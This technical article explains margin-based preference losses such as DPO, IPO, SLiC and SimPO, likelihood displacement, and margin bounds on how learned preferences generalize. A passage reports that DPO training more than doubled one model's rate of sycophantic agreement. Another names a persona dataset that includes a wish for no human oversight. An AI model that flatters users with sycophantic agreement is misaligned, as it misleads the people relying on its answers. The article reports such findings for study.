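# Margin-based preference losses and how learned preferences generalize

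## Preference pairs, margin losses and what "margin" means

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that it favours that one. This stage usually follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to imitate example responses.

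A loss is the number that training reduces, and most losses for preference optimization depend on a margin, which is the gap between the model's score for the better response and its score for the worse one. A growing margin is a less reliable sign of success for language models than in classical machine learning, where a large margin on the training data often goes together with good predictions on new data. One reason is that people use "margin" for several different quantities. Another is that the gap between two scores doesn't determine either score.

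### The probability of a whole response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prompt and the response so far, a neural network computes a vector, the hidden embedding. A matrix turns that vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product over its tokens:

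π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Logarithms turn the product into a sum. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 has probability 0.04 and log-probability −3.2. Each further token can only lower the sum, so long responses have tiny probabilities even when every token is likely. For example, 300 tokens at 0.8 each have a log-probability of about −67, or a probability near 10⁻²⁹. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so when one response's probability falls, the total probability of the others rises by the same amount.

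### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The label is relative, so a chosen response can be mediocre if the rejected one is worse. Some developers use this when they build pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) pairs a reasoning trace from a model with 32 billion parameters with one from a model with 0.6 billion, on the theory that a model learns more from the difference in quality than from the quality of either trace.

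Turning such labels into a training signal takes a model of how judges choose. The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assigns every response a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and makes the chance that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ depend on the difference:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of about 1.1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 75%, a difference of about 2.2 raises it to 90%, and no finite difference raises it to 100%. The model assumes that one scale underlies all the judgements, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged, so under this model comparisons can show how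 far apart two responses are, but not how good either one is.

The older way to use preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers add a linear layer to a language model's hidden representation and train it to output a reward r by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). This scorer is an explicit reward model. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a second language model to produce responses with high reward.

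### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate scorer. They start from the goal of the reinforcement learning stage, which is to maximize the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference model. The divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The reference model is a fixed copy, usually of the SFT model from which training starts, and β sets the price of moving away from it. This problem has an exact solution:

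π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards, from the optimal model to the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a language model can compute. Replacing π\* with the model in training, π, and maximizing the likelihood of the labels gives the DPO loss. Write m for the log-probability margin, log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x), and m₀ for the same quantity in the reference model. For one pair the loss is then

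L_DPO = −log σ(β(m − m₀))

The language model itself scores responses, using β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] as the reward. A language model used this way is called an implicit reward model.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−β(m − m₀)) · [∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)]

A training step moves against the gradient, so the bracketed term pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor in front scales both pushes. If training starts from the reference model, this factor, leaving out β, begins at one half. It rises towards 1 on pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly and falls towards zero on pairs that it orders correctly by a wide gap. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, removing the factor could make the model degenerate.

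### An endless margin, a fixed one, a threshold

The factor never reaches zero, so increasing the margin on a pair always lowers its DPO loss. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, regard this as a defect and trace it to the data. If y⁺ always beats y⁻, the Bradley-Terry model can match the data only with an infinite reward difference, and the best model under DPO gives y⁻ zero probability whatever the value of β. Judges may prefer y⁺ only 80% of the time, but a dataset with one or two verdicts on a pair can easily show y⁺ winning every time.

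Their alternative, IPO, replaces the logistic curve with a square:

L_IPO = (m − m₀ − 1/(2τ))²

In IPO, the regularization strength τ has the same role as β in DPO. The loss is zero when the margin exceeds the reference model's by exactly 1/(2τ), and it rises if the margin grows further. In the IPO paper's simplest example, there are two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and judges always prefer the same one. DPO drives the preferred response's probability to 1 for every value of β, while IPO stops at σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.62 for τ = 1 and 0.99 for τ = 0.1.

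SLiC uses a threshold. In the version that Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, apply to human preferences, the loss is

L_SLiC = max(0, δ − m) − λ log π(y_target | x)

The first term falls until the log-probability margin reaches δ, then stays flat. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so this term stops increasing the margin once the chosen response is about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. The loss uses no reference model. Instead, the second term keeps the model near its starting point by raising the probability of a target response, which either comes from the SFT data or is the best-ranked of the model's own samples.

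Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also drop the reference model, and they divide each log-probability by the number of tokens. Without that division, a long chosen response starts at a disadvantage that training has to make up by inflating the probability of long sequences. With m̄ for the difference between the two per-token averages, the loss is

L_SimPO = −log σ(β m̄ − γ)

The constant γ is a target margin, the amount by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. SimPO's loss keeps falling past this target, whereas SLiC's stops falling once the margin reaches δ. When β m̄ equals γ, the SimPO loss is still 0.693. Because γ shifts the logistic curve to the right without giving it a floor, the margin can grow without limit, as under DPO. Meng and colleagues found that raising γ improved the generated text at first but harmed it when the target became too large.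 Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, write the same shift as −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − γ), which covers DPO's rewards as well as SimPO's. They also let γ vary from pair to pair so that ambiguous pairs get a smaller target.

| Loss | Formula for one pair | Margin at which the push ends |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β(m − m₀)) | none; unbounded |
| IPO | (m − m₀ − 1/(2τ))² | fixed: a gain of exactly 1/(2τ) over the reference model |
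| SLiC | max(0, δ − m) − λ log π(y_target) | threshold: any m of at least δ |
| SimPO | −log σ(β m̄ − γ) | none; γ sets a target, but the loss falls beyond it |

Of the four, DPO is the one that open training reports of 2025 and 2026 mention most, often as a step between SFT and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) trains its reasoning models in that order and reports gains at each stage. *Thomson* (2026) describes two DPO stages, the second a warm start for reinforcement learning on research tasks with retrieval tools. *Ministral 3* (2026) uses an online variant, in which the current model writes two responses to each prompt and a reward model compares them. This stage comes after SFT for the instruction-following models and after reinforcement learning for the reasoning models. The loss weights each response by its estimated probability of being the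 better one, and with such soft labels the margin that minimizes the loss is finite. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports online DPO with β = 0.1 for both of its model sizes, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) reports DPO straight after SFT. *Bathys* (2026) compared DPO with KTO, a loss for single responses labeled desirable or undesirable, and kept KTO for its search agent. The two runs used the same preference pool in different forms, so the result compares whole recipes more than the losses themselves.

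### Three quantities called margin

The log-probability margin m compares the current model's log-probabilities for the two responses. It is positive when the model assigns a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one.

The reward margin is β(m − m₀), the quantity inside the DPO loss. It measures change from the reference model, so it starts at zero for every pair, and its sign can differ from that of m. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.20, and training moves them to 0.02 and 0.10. With β = 1, the reward margin is ln 4, or 1.39, so the pair counts as correctly ordered even though the rejected response is still five times as probable as the chosen one.

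Training logs usually plot the reward margin. *MINT* (2026), for instance, shows a DPO run on emotional-support conversations in which the mean reward margin climbs to about 1.8 while the validation loss falls from 0.69 to 0.34. The starting loss of 0.69 is ln 2, the loss of any pair with a reward margin of zero. Reward margins from different runs are hard to compare because β multiplies them. A reward margin of 1 means that the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of 2.7 if β is 1, and about 22,000 if β is 0.1.

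The normalized margin is a margin divided by the size of the weights that produce it. In an explicit reward model, the reward is a product w · h of a weight vector w and the hidden representation h, so the margin of a pair is w · (h⁺ − h⁻). Multiplying w by ten raises a margin of 0.5 to 5 and lowers the logistic loss on that pair from 0.47 to 0.007, but no pair changes its order because every margin grows by the same factor. Dividing by the length of w removes this effect of scaling. For this reason, margin bounds, the theorems that limit the error on new data, use the normalized margin, and neither m nor the reward margin can replace it. SimPO's division by the number of tokens is a separate operation that doesn't change the scale of the weights.

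### A margin that grows while the chosen response fades

In a hypothetical example with β = 1, the starting model is also the reference. For one prompt, it assigns probability 0.30 to the chosen response, 0.20 to the rejected one and 0.50 to all other responses together. After some DPO training, the chosen response has probability 0.03 and the rejected one 0.002.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
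| Chosen response | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Rejected response | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| All other responses | 0.50 | 0.968 |
| Log-probability margin | ln 1.5 = 0.405 | ln 15 = 2.708 |
| Reward margin | 0 | ln 10 = 2.303 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.095 |

The probability of the chosen response fell by a factor of 10 and that of the rejected response by a factor of 100, so the odds of chosen over rejected improved tenfold. The run looks good on every metric in a usual training log, but the model is now a tenth as likely to give the response the judge preferred, and 97% of its probability is on responses outside the pair.

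Now suppose that training had instead moved the chosen response up to 0.60 and the rejected one down to 0.04. The odds are again 15 to 1 and the reward margin is again ln 10, so the DPO loss is again 0.095. IPO also gives both outcomes the same loss because its formula contains the same difference, and so does SimPO if both responses have the same length. SLiC's threshold term is the same in both cases too, but its second term differs when the chosen response serves as the target, because −log π is 3.51 in the first outcome and 0.51 in the second.

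A margin-based loss specifies the ideal difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, but not the ideal value of either one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this under-specification in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. The margin can grow because the chosen response becomes more likely, because the rejected one becomes less likely, or because both become less likely and the rejected one falls faster, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains for DPO. Yuan and colleagues add that it can also grow when both become more likely and the chosen one rises faster. That case matters for safety training, where the purpose may be to make a harmful response less likely.

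*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for when training lowers the preference loss but leaves the average log-probability of the chosen responses below its starting value. The paper also applies the term to a single pair when the log-probability of its chosen response falls. The displacement is benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In the example, 0.468 of the probability moved to other responses, and the loss does not depend on which ones received it. Displacement can happen even though the gradient pushes the chosen response up, because the push against the rejected response acts on the same parameters and can lower the chosen response's probability too.

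### Three senses of generalizing

Claims that a preference-trained model "generalizes" can refer to three different achievements.

One test has the model score and rank unseen pairs, made of new prompts and responses from the same source as the training data. *MINT* reports that accuracy on held-out pairs rises from near chance to about 0.84. The test uses only two scores per pair and ignores the rest of the distribution. The trained model in the example above would pass it easily.

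Ranking out-of-distribution pairs is a harder test because they come from a different source or are of a different kind than the training pairs. RLHF depends on this ability by design, since the explicit reward model learns from one collection of responses and must then score whatever the language model writes as reinforcement learning changes that model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues list this step among the approximations on which RLHF rests.

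The remaining sense is generating good responses. Here the model samples from its whole distribution instead of comparing two supplied candidates. The model in the example prefers the chosen response to the rejected one by 15 to 1, but produces it only 3% of the time. Good ranking figures therefore do not guarantee good responses, and developers have seen this in practice. When Zhao and colleagues applied SLiC directly to human comparisons of other models' summaries, the margin term of the loss fell as expected, but the model's summaries kept getting longer. The first DPO run in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* converged but left the model less accurate on benchmarks than the SFT checkpoint it started from. The developers suspected a clash with mechanisms that balance the load between parts of that architecture, and the problem went away after they made adjustments that included switching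 those mechanisms off. Preference training can also change behaviour unintentionally. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during its DPO stage.

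## What margin bounds say about ranking new pairs

Ranking new pairs from the training source is the easiest of the three achievements to study, because learning theory already has theorems for it. The theorems come from binary classification, the task of sorting points into two groups, and they apply to preference pairs after one rewriting step.

For an explicit reward model, the margin of a pair is w · ψ, where ψ = h⁺ − h⁻ is the pair's feature difference. Each pair is thus a single point ψ, and the model orders the pair correctly if ψ lies on the positive side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to w. Suppose h⁺ = (3, 1) and h⁻ = (1, 2), so ψ = (2, −1). The weights w = (1, 1) give a margin of 1 and order the pair correctly, while w = (1, 3) give −1 and reverse it. Any feature with the same value for both responses cancels in ψ and does not affect the ranking.

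### The classical bound

A margin bound limits the error on new pairs by using the margins on the training pairs. The version below is a special case of a theorem by Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. The textbook *Foundations of Machine Learning* by Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar contains a ranking bound of the same form. Suppose that someone draws n training pairs independently from some distribution, that no feature difference is longer than R, and that the weight vector w is no longer than Λ. Fix a threshold ρ > 0 in advance. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training pairs, every such w satisfies

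Pr(w · ψ ≤ 0) ≤ S(ρ) + 2ΛR / (ρ√n) + √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)

The left side is the probability that the model fails to order a new pair from the same distribution correctly. S(ρ) is the share of training pairs with a margin below ρ, including all misordered pairs. The middle term, the capacity term, is an upper bound on how well weights of length Λ could fit labels assigned by coin toss. If a model can fit such labels with a wide margin, there is little reason to trust its fit to real ones. The last term accounts for the risk that the training sample is unrepresentative.

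With Λ = R = 1, ρ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 pairs, the capacity term is 0.063 and the last term is 0.009. If 5% of the training pairs have margins below 0.1, the model misorders at most 12.2% of new pairs. With only 1,000 pairs, the bound rises to 77%, which is worse than guessing. The main attraction of margin bounds is that they don't depend on the number of features, so the guarantee is the same for ten features as for ten thousand. However, halving ρ quadruples the number of pairs needed to keep the capacity term the same.

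### Why a rising margin curve proves little

Doubling w in the example doubles every margin and raises Λ from 1 to 2. If ρ also doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2, the same pairs fall below the threshold and Λ/ρ is still 10, so all three terms keep their values and the guarantee is still 12.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.1 leaves fewer pairs below the threshold but doubles the capacity term to 0.126, so it doesn't help in general. The bound depends on ρ/Λ, which is a normalized margin.

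The actual error on new pairs stays the same too, since rescaling w doesn't change the order of any pair. So a margin curve in a training log can rise because w has turned in a better direction or because it has grown longer, and we can't tell which from the curve alone. On separable pairs both happen at once, since w grows without limit while gradient descent slowly turns it towards the maximum-margin direction. To find evidence of generalization in a log, a reader needs the margin divided by the length of w, or simply the accuracy on held-out pairs.

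The same reasoning applies to a fixed target margin in the loss. A linear model can meet a target of 1 by making w longer, without changing the order of any pair. Chittepu and colleagues tried a fixed target of 1 in DPO with Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by language models. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 71.2% with and without the target. This result fits the argument, although the argument doesn't strictly predict it, because DPO rewards aren't linear in all of a network's weights.

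### What changes with a language model

The classical bound treats h as fixed, but preference training usually changes the whole network that produces h. A measure of the capacity of all the layers together must then replace Λ. One common choice is the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. For a network of 32 layers with norm 2 each, the product is about 4 billion. No dataset is large enough to bring the capacity term below 1, so the upper bound on the probability exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

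The theorem also assumes that the training pairs are independent, but developers often collect several responses to one prompt and form pairs from them. Four responses yield six pairs, so a dataset of 60,000 pairs built this way has only 10,000 independent prompts. Using 10,000 instead of 60,000 in the formula makes the capacity term about 2.4 times as large. The theorem covers only new pairs from the same distribution as the training pairs, so it doesn't cover responses from a different model or a new kind of request.

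Normalized margins could be useful to measure even when the bound is vacuous, if models with larger ones tended to generalize better. The evidence from image classifiers is mixed. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) found that normalized margins measured at several layers correlated strongly with the gap between training and test accuracy. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. A measure based on the product of layer norms had a strong negative correlation with generalization, so networks expected to do worse by this measure tended to do better. The choice of normalization therefore matters a great deal, and the one taken directly from the theory can give misleading predictions.

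A developer with a finished model can estimate its accuracy on new pairs better from held-out pairs than from a margin bound. If the model orders 80% of 2,000 held-out pairs correctly, the usual 95% interval extends less than two percentage points either way. No margin bound for a large network is nearly that precise. Theory can still help explain why some training sets or losses lead to better generalization than others, and two recent analyses attempt this for preference learning.

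### A separate target for each pair

Chittepu and colleagues start from the fact that some preferences are stronger than others. They show an annotator two preference pairs at once and ask in which of them the chosen response is more clearly better. The model's current reward margin on the weaker pair then becomes the target margin for the stronger one. Write γᵢ for the target of pair i. The loss on that pair is ln(1 + exp(γᵢ − w · ψᵢ)), the logistic loss shifted to the right by γᵢ, and L̂ is its average over the training set. Under the same assumptions as before, with positive targets drawn together with the pairs, their theorem is

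Pr(w · ψ ≤ 0) ≤ L̂ / ln 2 + (2ΛR / n) · √(Σᵢ 1/γᵢ²) + √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)

If all targets equal ρ, the capacity term in the middle is again 2ΛR / (ρ√n). If they differ, the small ones dominate it. With a hundred targets of 1, the square root in that term equals 10. Changing ten of them to 0.1 raises it to about 33, which more than triples the capacity term.

The first term is also hard to make small. A pair that exactly meets its target has a loss of ln 2, so it contributes 1 to the average. To bring this term down to 0.1, margins have to exceed their targets by about 2.6 on every pair. An intermediate step in the proof gives a tighter bound, in which a pair that meets its target contributes nothing, but developers don't train on the loss in that bound.

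In their experiments, the researchers built the comparisons in two ways. Random sampling compares arbitrary pairs, so the preference to be trained is more often a strong one. Iterative sampling gives every preference an equal number of weaker partners, which adds more small targets and so increases the capacity term. The bound therefore favours random sampling. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback. RewardBench is a collection of pairs from other sources. For the win rate, a separate reward model, UltraRM, compared each model's responses with those of plain DPO.

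| Training | Accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench score | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5 | – |
| Fixed target of 1 | 71.2% | 75.8 | 54.9% |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.1% | 78.9 | 62.4% |
| Compared preferences, iterative | 80.0% | 76.7 | 57.8% |

Random sampling did better than iterative sampling on RewardBench and on generated text, as one would expect from the bound. But iterative sampling scored nine points higher on held-out pairs from the training source, the closest of the three tests to the theorem's setting. The bound therefore explains the results poorly, although they don't refute the theorem, since a looser upper limit is compatible with a smaller error. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the capacity term matters more when the test data differ from the training data, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

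A further experiment weakens the evidence for a link between margins and accuracy. When the researchers replaced the comparison labels with coin tosses, the accuracy of the iterative version rose slightly. They conclude that the iterative version's lead may come mainly from its sampling, which repeats weak preferences more often, and not from information about preference strength.

They also list three ways their method violates the theorem's assumptions, so they offer the bound as intuition for the method rather than a guarantee. The targets come from a slowly updated copy of the model and change during training. Clipping allows a target of zero, which makes 1/γᵢ² infinite. The training examples aren't independent, because each preference appears in several comparisons.

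### How training pairs move an unseen pair

Another approach follows the margins through training instead of searching over all possible weights. Im and Li (2024) use it in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* to study DPO after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. This setting is closer to practice than training until the loss is nearly zero, as some theories assume.

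Their main analysis covers responses of a single token, such as Yes or No, and trains only the last layer of the network. Write g(x) for the fixed embedding of the prompt and W for the matrix that turns it into token scores. Both responses follow the same prompt, so the softmax normalization cancels and the reward margin is

u = β (y⁺ − y⁻) · (W − W₀) g(x)

Here W₀ is the reference model's matrix, and y⁺ and y⁻ each have a 1 at their token's position and zeros elsewhere. The margin is linear in the change W − W₀, so the scaling argument holds exactly, with W − W₀ in place of w.

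Let training proceed in infinitely small steps, with a constant τ that sets the pace. Marking the unseen pair with a tilde, its reward margin changes at the rate

τ · dũ/dt = (β²/N) Σᵢ σ(−uᵢ) · [(ỹ⁺ − ỹ⁻) · (yᵢ⁺ − yᵢ⁻)] · [g(x̃) · g(xᵢ)]

Each of the N training pairs contributes a product of three factors to the sum. The factor σ(−uᵢ) comes from the DPO gradient and starts at one half. The first bracket compares the labels. It is 2 if both pairs prefer the same token over the same alternative, −2 if the preferences are reversed, 1 or −1 if the pairs have one token in common, and 0 if they have none. The second bracket is the similarity of the two prompts' embeddings.

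Suppose a new statement expresses dislike of risk, and the desired answer is Yes. A training statement that also expresses dislike of risk has the same label, and if its similarity to the new statement is 0.9, it contributes ½ · 2 · 0.9 = 0.9 at the start of training. A training statement that expresses love of risk has the reversed label. If its similarity to the new statement is 0.3, it contributes −0.3 and pushes the model toward the wrong answer, but if the similarity is −0.3, it contributes +0.3 and helps. Whether the model generalizes therefore depends on how the pretrained embeddings arrange the prompts.

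Im and Li note that other losses change only the factor σ(−uᵢ). For a form of IPO with a target of 1, the factor becomes 2(1 − uᵢ), so a pair that overshoots the target lowers the margins of similar unseen pairs. For a form of SLiC with a threshold of 1, the factor is 1 below the threshold and 0 above it, so a pair above the threshold no longer affects other pairs.

### The cluster assumptions

To turn the equation into a guarantee, Im and Li assume that the data consist of K concepts, such as attitudes to risk or political views. Each concept has two clusters of prompts with opposite labels, and each cluster has Q training samples, so N = 2KQ. An embedding has the form

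g(x) = b·e ± c + noise

All prompts share the vector e, whose length b is between ¼ and ½. Each concept has its own unit vector c, perpendicular to those of other concepts. The vector c has a plus sign for one cluster and a minus sign for the other. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation v in each of d dimensions.

With this arrangement, samples from both clusters of a concept increase the margin on a new prompt. Ignoring noise, the prompt has similarity 1 + b² to its own cluster and b² − 1 to the opposite one. The second similarity is negative, but so is the label factor, so their product is positive. Other concepts interfere only if they use the same response tokens, and the theorem allows at most four such concepts if b is ¼ and at most one if b is ½.

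Under these conditions, with high probability, all training pairs have reward margins between (ln 3)/40 ≈ 0.027 and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 at a time proportional to K/β². The DPO loss on each pair is then between 0.29 and 0.68, compared with 0.69 at the start. The upper limit keeps the analysis manageable because σ(−uᵢ), the weight on each pair's gradient, is still at least ¼, half its initial value.

A positive reward margin can still leave the rejected response more probable than the chosen one. With β = 0.1, a reward margin of 0.027 multiplies the reference model's odds of chosen over rejected by 1.3. The bound therefore guarantees a reversal only where the reference model made the rejected response at most 1.3 times as probable as the chosen one. Im and Li note that, because of the upper limit on the margin, no pair flips if that ratio exceeds 3 to the power 1/β, about 59,000 for β = 0.1.

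### How many samples the guarantee needs

The theorem for unseen pairs gives an upper bound on the share of new pairs with a reward margin of zero or less. In its simplified 2024 form, the bound is 2KQ² exp(−Q^(1/4)/6), where K is the number of concepts and Q is the number of samples per cluster. For small Q, the Q² factor outweighs the exponential and the bound is far above 1. Even with a single concept, it drops below 1 only near Q = 5.6 billion, so it is useless for any real dataset.

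The revised version, *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2025), has a much better exponent, and its appendix gives a general formula that is tighter still: 2KQ² exp(−ε² / (2(2 + dv² + εv))). When no two concepts share response tokens, ε can be as large as 1/(32v). The last row of the table uses this largest ε with the paper's choices of d = 5Q and v = 1/(32√Q).

| Version of the bound | Limit for one concept | Below 1 from |
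|---|---|---|
| 2024, simplified | 2Q² exp(−Q^(1/4)/6) | 5.6 billion samples per cluster |
| 2025, main text | 2Q² exp(−Q/45) | about 610 |
| 2025, appendix | 2Q² exp(−Q/4.07) | 31 |

The revised paper's scaling law also comes from the main-text limit. Under this law, the number of samples needed per concept grows with the logarithm of the number of concepts, so going from one concept to a thousand raises it only from 610 to about 960.

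Each limit holds only with some probability over the draw of the training set. The formula in the main text of the revision gives a probability above zero only beyond about 143,000 samples per cluster. The appendix formula does so from about 190 samples per cluster, provided that a constant the proof leaves unspecified isn't very small.

The limit falls rapidly with Q because the choice v = 1/(32√Q) makes the noise shrink as the dataset grows, so a cluster with four times as many samples has to be half as wide. This assumption is questionable, since real clusters don't get narrower when more examples are collected. If v and d stay fixed, so does ε, and the limit grows with Q² instead of falling.

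Im and Li measured the spread of real clusters after scaling the embeddings to an average length of about 1. The mean squared distance from a cluster's centre was 0.227, which they consider relatively small. But the 2025 bounds rest on choices that make this quantity, dv², equal to 0.005. Even if the measured spread were divided evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the case most favourable to the formula, the appendix formula would give an error limit of about 8,000 for one concept with 450 samples per cluster. The numbers in the table therefore follow from the assumed tightness of the clusters, and the theorem provides no usable error limit for the embeddings Im and Li measured.

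### The persona experiments

The experiments test the trends that the theory predicts, not the bound itself. Im and Li used Anthropic's collection of statements about personality traits, political views and attitudes to AI. For each persona, the collection has 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't. The prompt asks whether the model would say the statement, and the preferred answer is Yes if the statement fits the persona and No if it doesn't. They trained on 90% of the statements, which gives the 450 per cluster, and tested on the rest.

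They first compared the embeddings of different personas in Llama-3.1-8B. The average cosine similarity was high, but it was close to zero after they subtracted the common component, as the assumption of perpendicular concepts requires. The high similarity before subtraction means that the common component is larger than the theorem allows, because with b at most ½, the centres of two concepts can have a cosine similarity of at most 0.2. All personas also use the same two response tokens, whereas the theorem permits only limited overlap.

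They then trained on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas at a time with β = 0.01, once updating only the last layer and once updating the whole network. With more personas, reward margins grew less in the same number of steps, and margins on test statements changed similarly to those on training statements. Both findings match the equation for unseen pairs, and they held even when the whole network was trained, which the theory doesn't cover. As the number of personas increased from one to eight, test error rose from zero to 5.6% for Mistral-7B and from zero to 18.3% for Qwen3-8B. Error rose almost linearly with the number of personas in all three models, with R² of at least 0.95.

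The evidence for a scaling law is weaker than these fits suggest. The lines for Mistral and Qwen are each fitted to only four points. The sets of personas also aren't nested. The single persona was a belief in rule utilitarianism, while the set of two combined agreeableness with an occasional wish for no human oversight. Some of the increase in error could therefore come from harder personas instead of more of them. Mistral's runs also ended with average training margins between 1.7 and 2.0, and the theorem only covers training up to a margin of ln 3.

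The guarantee does not cover longer responses. Once the chosen and rejected responses differ in one token, the model computes the next token from different hidden states, so the normalization no longer cancels. Im and Li derive an equation for this case, with extra terms for the probabilities the model gives to other tokens, but they do not prove a bound on the error.

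## Whether a low preference loss ensures correct ranking

Margin bounds use the margins on the training pairs, but developers usually monitor the loss. The average DPO loss also gives a loose upper bound on ranking errors. A pair with a reward margin of zero or less has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.693, so the share of such pairs can't exceed the average loss divided by 0.693. The *MINT* run had a validation loss of 0.34, so at most 49% of pairs could be misordered, and the actual share was about 16%.

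The limit is tight only when the loss is close to zero, and disagreement among judges keeps it well above zero. If judges split 80 to 20 on every pair, even a perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.50. Theorists therefore study the excess loss, the amount by which a model's loss on new pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss. Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether a small excess loss ensures correct ranking. In both, a model ranks a pair correctly if the reward margin u = β(m − m₀) has the right sign.

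### Excess loss against every possible function

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, treat DPO as a classifier that predicts which of two responses a judge will prefer. They define contextual preference accuracy as the share of judgements that agree with the sign of the reward margin, with half credit when the margin is zero. If a fraction η of judges prefer the first response, the best possible accuracy on that pair is the larger of η and 1 − η, so a perfect ranking scores only 80% where judges split 80 to 20.

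Write P(f) for the accuracy of a predictor f, L(f) for its expected loss on new pairs, and P\* and L\* for the best values that any function can reach, including functions that no language model could compute. The calibration inequality is

P\* − P(f) ≤ √2 · √(L(f) − L\*)

An excess loss of 0.02 thus allows a shortfall in accuracy of √0.04 = 0.2.

The proof starts with a single pair. Let q = σ(u) be the model's predicted probability that a judge prefers the first response. The excess loss on the pair equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true split η and the prediction q, and by Pinsker's inequality, |η − q| is at most the square root of half that divergence. Misordering the pair lowers accuracy by |2η − 1|. This happens only when η and q are on opposite sides of one half, so the reduction is at most 2|η − q|. Combining these bounds gives the inequality for one pair, and averaging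 over pairs preserves it because the square root is concave. Wills and colleagues present the result as standard classification theory applied to DPO.

The accuracy that a given loss guarantees depends heavily on how much judges disagree. If judges split 80 to 20 on every pair, a loss of 0.52 is an excess of 0.02, so the accuracy is at least 60%. Misordering a pair lowers the accuracy on it from 80% to 20%, so the model misorders at most a third of pairs. If judges were unanimous, L\* would be zero and the same loss would be all excess. The inequality would then allow an accuracy shortfall of up to 1.02, which rules out nothing because the shortfall can't exceed 1. A developer can't tell which case applies from a dataset with one verdict per pair.

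The inequality also depends on the expected loss on new pairs, which developers have to estimate from a sample. Wills and colleagues add terms to account for the estimation error, one of which depends only on the number of pairs, the confidence level and the range of the scores. With 100,000 pairs, 95% confidence and scores between −1 and 1, this term is 0.018. Because the inequality takes a square root, this term alone allows a shortfall of 19 percentage points.

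### Preferences that no single score can represent

DPO always predicts a preference from the difference between two scores, so it can't represent every function of two responses. Around a triangle of three responses, these differences sum to zero: (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0. Human preferences may not satisfy this constraint. Suppose that 73% of judges prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, which gives log-odds of about 1 for each pair. Scores that match both preferences must give log-odds of about 2 for A over C, which corresponds to 88% of judges. If only 73% prefer A to C, the log-odds around the triangle sum to about 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 instead of zero.

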